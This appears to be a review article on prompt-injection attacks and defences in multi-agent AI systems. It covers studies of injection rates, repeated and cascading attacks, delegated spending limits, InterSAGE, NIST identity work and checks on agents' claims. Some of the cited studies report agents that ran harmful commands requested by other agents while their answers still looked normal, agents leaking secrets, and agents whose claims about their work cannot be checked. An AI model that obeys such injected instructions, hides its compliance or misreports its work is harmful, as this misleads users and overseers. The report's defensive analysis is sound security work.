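In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), one agent asked another to run a harmful command, and every model tested ran it. The models also kept giving correct answers to their original tasks, so a user who looked only at the answers would have noticed nothing. They seemed to apply different rules to requests from agents than to requests from people. However, the result counts models rather than attempts, so a model may not have complied on every attempt, and the receiving agents already had access to a command line.

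*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. The attacker controlled some of the content the agents read, but none of the agents. Injections succeeded 31% of the time in messages between agents and 43% of the time in outside content, such as replies from other online services.

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found more resistance. Attempts to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret mostly failed. In a system that used A2A, an attack message failed in all five trials when sent once, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. With so few trials, an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail all five in about one test out of 20.

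If each message had a 6% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 60% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁵), which would explain both A2A results. An agent should therefore stop dealing with a sender after a few suspicious messages. This fails if the sender can return under a new name, just as an attacker with many certificates can pose as many cars.

The three studies used different requests, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. The receiving agents could already run commands, but revealing a secret went against their instructions.

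### Whether weaker models are more exposed

*IterInject* (2026) tested four models, in 248 cases each, against an attack that revises its text after each failure. The attack succeeded in 35% of cases against GLM-5.1, 60% against MiniMax-M2.7, 65% against Qwen3.5-27B and 96% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Successful attacks took an average of 6.2 attempts against GLM-5.1 and 1.6 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

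The choice of model clearly matters, but these figures don't show that weaker models are generally more vulnerable, because the four models come from different companies and differ in safety training as well as ability. The attacks also came through tools, not from other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, where the request came from another agent, every model tested was vulnerable.

In a mixed population, an attacker can choose which agent to approach. If a well-protected personal agent relies on a poorly protected specialist, the attacker can send the specialist an instruction to pass on. The personal agent then receives that instruction from a partner it trusts.

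### How far an error spreads

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains how an attack can spread from one agent to another. Agents often carry out a coordinating agent's instructions without checking them, and a compromised agent can pass on an attack in its normal output, so the attacker needs no access to the channel between the agents. The survey cites a 2024 experiment in which a single image, shown to one agent, spread to more than a million others.

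Whether an attack spreads depends on how many agents each compromised agent writes to and how often the message works. At the 31% rate, an agent that writes to three others compromises 0.93 of them on average, so the attack fades. With four recipients the average is 1.24, and the tenth round compromises almost nine times as many agents as the attack started with. The threshold for spreading is 1, as it is for a disturbance in a line of cars. These figures assume that every recipient is new and equally vulnerable.

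Six agents are too few to test growth over many rounds. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacks that cascaded from agent to agent succeeded 28% of the time, and a successful one did more damage than any other kind of attack because it affected the whole system. But attacks do not always spread. In one group chat in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, an agent revealed the secret and the other two did not repeat it.

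Teams of agents also fail without an attacker. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a single robot agent completed the easiest task in 70% of runs, but a team completed it in only two of five runs (40%). With so few runs and so many ordinary failures, it is hard to tell how much harm an attack adds.

The same study describes an agent that came to believe a fridge was broken. It couldn't carry out the attacker's alternative, but the false belief still disrupted its task. "The fridge is broken" is a factual claim, so a filter that looks only for instructions could miss it.

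### Separating text from decisions

One defence is to replace free text with typed messages, in which every field has a fixed meaning. A quote could consist of a price, a date and the firm's identifier, leaving no room for a sentence about door codes. The drawback is that senders can't report anything the fields don't cover, just as the dishwasher's owner couldn't report a fault that wasn't on the web form's list.

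Li, Liu and Yuen (2025), in *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization*, propose three types of signed message: PLAN states an intention, ACT calls a tool and OBSERVE returns the result. An ACT message can also include a deadline and a cost cap. In their prototype, signing and checking added 0.03 milliseconds to each request and enlarged a 1,964-byte message to 2,560 bytes. Signing therefore adds little overhead, but every PLAN message must contain a field of ordinary language, which can carry a prompt injection as easily as an email can.

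When free text is unavoidable, a developer can divide the work between two components. A language model with no tools and no private data reads the firm's message and fills in a form with the price and date. Ordinary software checks that the price is a number and the date is in the future. The second component, which can spend money, receives only the form. If the message asks for the door code, the model reading it doesn't have the code and couldn't send it. But if the firm's agent lies about the price, the false price can still pass the check and reach the component that spends money.

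*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) recommends a similar division, with conventional software handling predictable tasks, because an attacker has fewer openings when fewer steps involve a language model.

Another approach is to score each message for trustworthiness. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) computes this score from a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the others. The method detected more than 70% of malicious messages even with three malicious agents in the group, and more than 79% in a test with GPT-4o, a stronger model. At 79%, an attacker who sends three messages has about an even chance of getting at least one through, if the detector's errors are independent. The score is therefore useful for flagging suspicious messages, but a good score alone shouldn't be enough to release money.

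### A chain of three agents

Since some injections will succeed, it makes sense to limit what a compromised agent can do. Suppose the owner lets a household agent spend up to $200 on the dishwasher. The household agent delegates the job to a repair agent, which asks a parts agent to buy a pump.

| Agent | Permission | Spending limit | Expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household agent | Arrange the repair | $200 | Friday |
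| Repair agent | Book a visit and order parts | $150 | Thursday |
| Parts agent | Order one drain pump | $40 | Wednesday |

Each agent signs the permission it passes on, and no permission can exceed the one above it. A purchase then works as follows.

1. The parts agent finds a pump for $38 and sends the order to a payment service with all three permissions.
2. The service checks the signatures and expiry dates, and confirms that each permission is no broader than the one above.
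3. It pays the shop and deducts $38 from all three limits, leaving $162, $112 and $2.

If a message had persuaded the parts agent to buy a $90 pump instead, the service would have refused. An attacker could take at most $40 through this agent. However, a $38 pump for the wrong dishwasher would pass every check.

Without the deduction in step 3, the repair agent could permit three parts agents to spend $150 each. Each permission would obey the rule, but the agents could spend $450 in total.

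The limits also reduce the number of questions the owner has to answer. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests click "allow" without thinking. It points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry permission information along a chain so that authority shrinks at each step.

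Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, argues against forbidding delegation altogether. If the household agent can't pass on a $150 permission, the easiest alternative is to share its own login, which gives the repair agent access to the full $200 and hides who spent it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, lists what good delegation needs, including the ability to share part of a permission, revoke it, assign responsibility for it and pass it to another organisation.

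Shrinking limits can still fail if an agent can use a partner's permissions. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes how a compromised agent can use A2A to reach tools that only its partner may use. If the parts agent asks the household agent to read the owner's email, the household agent should apply the parts agent's permissions, not its own.

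### InterSAGE and the safe Internet of Agents

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds shrinking authority into a set of protocols that would work alongside A2A and MCP. A registry gives each agent an identity card that names its developer, code, operator and deployment setting, and sets an upper limit on what it may ever do. An A2A Agent Card, even a signed one, contains only what its operator chose to declare. InterSAGE also requires signed credentials for an agent's skills, which prove who issued a skill but not how well the agent performs it.

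Before two agents work together, each signs a fresh random number to prove that it holds its private key. They may then use only permissions that appear on both cards and that the receiving agent's own policy allows:

session permissions = policy ∩ (card A ∩ card B)

An agent can delegate part of its authority to a child agent, but only until its own card expires. Revoking the parent's card also revokes the cards of all its descendants. A protected component called the kernel holds the private key and signs a log of every action. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes.

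The permission formula is awkward for agents with different jobs. If the personal agent may read the owner's calendar and the manufacturer's agent may edit the technicians' diaries, the overlap contains neither permission. The companies would have to agree on a shared permission, such as "request a visit". InterSAGE also prevents delegation between organisations, because a child agent must belong to the same organisation as its parent. The chain of three agents would work if one provider ran them all, but an outside repair agent would have to deal with the household agent as a separate party.

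Anyone who can read the two agents' messages can also calculate their "shared secret", because the agents make it by hashing four values that they have just sent each other. An encrypted connection would hide the values, but Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept messages, and their protocol steps include no encryption.

InterSAGE is only a design so far. Zou and colleagues call their work a "positioning paper" and leave detailed proofs, performance tests and deployment experience to later publications. They compare InterSAGE with rival systems by reasoning about how the designs should behave, without testing them. They also exclude prompt injections that make an agent misuse its legitimate powers. The order for the wrong pump would therefore come with a valid identity and permission and a correctly signed log entry.

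Wibowo and Polyzos pay more attention to what happens inside the agent. Their literature review, which includes no experiments, covers single agents, closed groups and open networks. Its main principle is that each component that adds an ability also gives attackers a way in. For example, an agent that stores malicious text in memory may act on it weeks later, so they recommend checking stored text again when the agent retrieves it. They also warn that an attacker can manipulate the feedback an agent uses to correct itself, so self-review is a poor safeguard where that is possible.

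### Agent identity standards in late 2026

Official work is at an earlier stage than the proposals. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April, including on ways to prevent prompt injection. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, responded to a separate NIST request for information that agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

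NIST's August post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. This is easier within a company than for consumers. A repair firm has little control over a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared a password with it, the firm may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Work on credentials that link a consumer's agent to its user is still at an early stage.

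On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting access tokens, such as OAuth tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The guidelines are useful for agents but not specific to them. On 27 October, NIST continued its series on agents with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme for a talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses to the February paper but still calls the demonstration project "planned".

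### What logs and revocation can repair

An agent's action log may look normal even after a successful prompt injection. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on official security guidance, describes compromised agents that could approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. To find the cause, an investigator also needs the text the agent read before it acted.

That text may have appeared many steps earlier. In the single-agent tests from *When Prompts Control Robots*, agents that received an injection directly usually went off course at once or one step later. When the injection was in something the agent observed, the median delay was between 5 and 19 steps, depending on the attack. A log that kept only the last few messages would often omit the cause.

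Revocation stops an agent from using its authority again, but it doesn't return the pump or remove malicious text from another agent's memory. After revoking the parts agent's authority, the household agent would have to trace every message the parts agent had sent and check what the recipients did with it.

### Checking that the work is done

A car can use its radar to check another car's claim that it is braking hard. AI agents make claims about bookings, payments and people's wishes, so each kind of claim needs its own check.

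| Claim | Independent check | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The visit is booked" | Look up the booking on the firm's own system | Whether the technician will come |
| "The dishwasher is fixed" | Run it and see whether it drains | Whether the repair will last |
| "My user agreed to $180" | Get a confirmation from the user's phone that shows the firm and the amount | Whether the user read it |
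| "I asked five firms" | Ask the firms | Whether the agent compared their answers fairly |
| "This is my lowest price" | None | Everything |
| "I deleted your address" | None | Everything |

A check on an agent's claim is independent only if the evidence arrives by a route that the agent doesn't control. A booking number in the agent's message proves nothing until somebody looks it up. A second agent's opinion adds little if that agent runs on the same model and has read the same message, because it may miss the same errors, just as two drivers behind the same van can have the same blind spot.

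Physical evidence can help verify some claims. Hatami and colleagues describe how the hum of the electricity supply leaves a trace in audio and video recordings, which can help confirm when and where they were made. Collecting enough of the signal takes 15 to 20 seconds. That is far too slow for power grid protection equipment, which works in cycles of 4 milliseconds, but it would be fast enough to check a technician's video of a finished repair.

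An agent's claim that its user agreed needs careful checking, because a login shows only that somebody had the user's credentials. The separate approval channel that A2A recommends also has to show the exact amount, or an agent could present approval for a $60 inspection as approval for a $180 repair. Even when the amount is shown, a user tired of repeated approval requests may approve without reading.

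If the owner has no way to check a claim, they can try to avoid relying on it. A second quote is more useful than a promise that the first was the lowest. The owner can withhold the address until the firm confirms the visit, and wait to pay until the dishwasher drains. Paying after the repair shifts the risk to the firm, which then has to trust any report from the owner that the repair failed.

### Private information between personal agents

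Leaks are harder to deal with, because nobody can make another agent forget what it has learned. Hylak reproduces two September 2026 posts by users of Instinct, a personal agent. One user had Instinct ask their sister's agent for her Netflix code. Another asked Instinct to plan a surprise with their boyfriend's agent, then posted the text the boyfriend had received from his agent.

Neither case required an injection or a false identity. The boyfriend's agent may even have served him properly by telling him about a message that concerned him. The agents needed information about what the people involved would have wanted, which a permission to read messages or orders doesn't provide.

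Hylak expects this to shift security from fixed rules outside the model to the model's judgement, including its grasp of what he calls the "social contract". Fixed rules would produce so many permission requests that people would switch them off. He is probably right that no list of rules can cover every case like the surprise party. But the injection results show that relying on judgement alone is risky, because the model that decides whether to share a secret also reads the request for it.

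Hylak also suggests dividing private information between agents. An agent that helps with someone's mental health needs to know a lot about them, but it shouldn't be able to message their co-workers. This protects the person only if the agent can't ask another agent to send the message.

For simple requests, an agent could answer fixed questions without sharing the underlying data. The roommate's agent could ask "Has anyone bought dish soap this month?" and get a yes or no without seeing the list of orders. If it could choose its own questions, however, ten yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one order among 1,024. The answering agent therefore has to limit both the subject and the number of questions.
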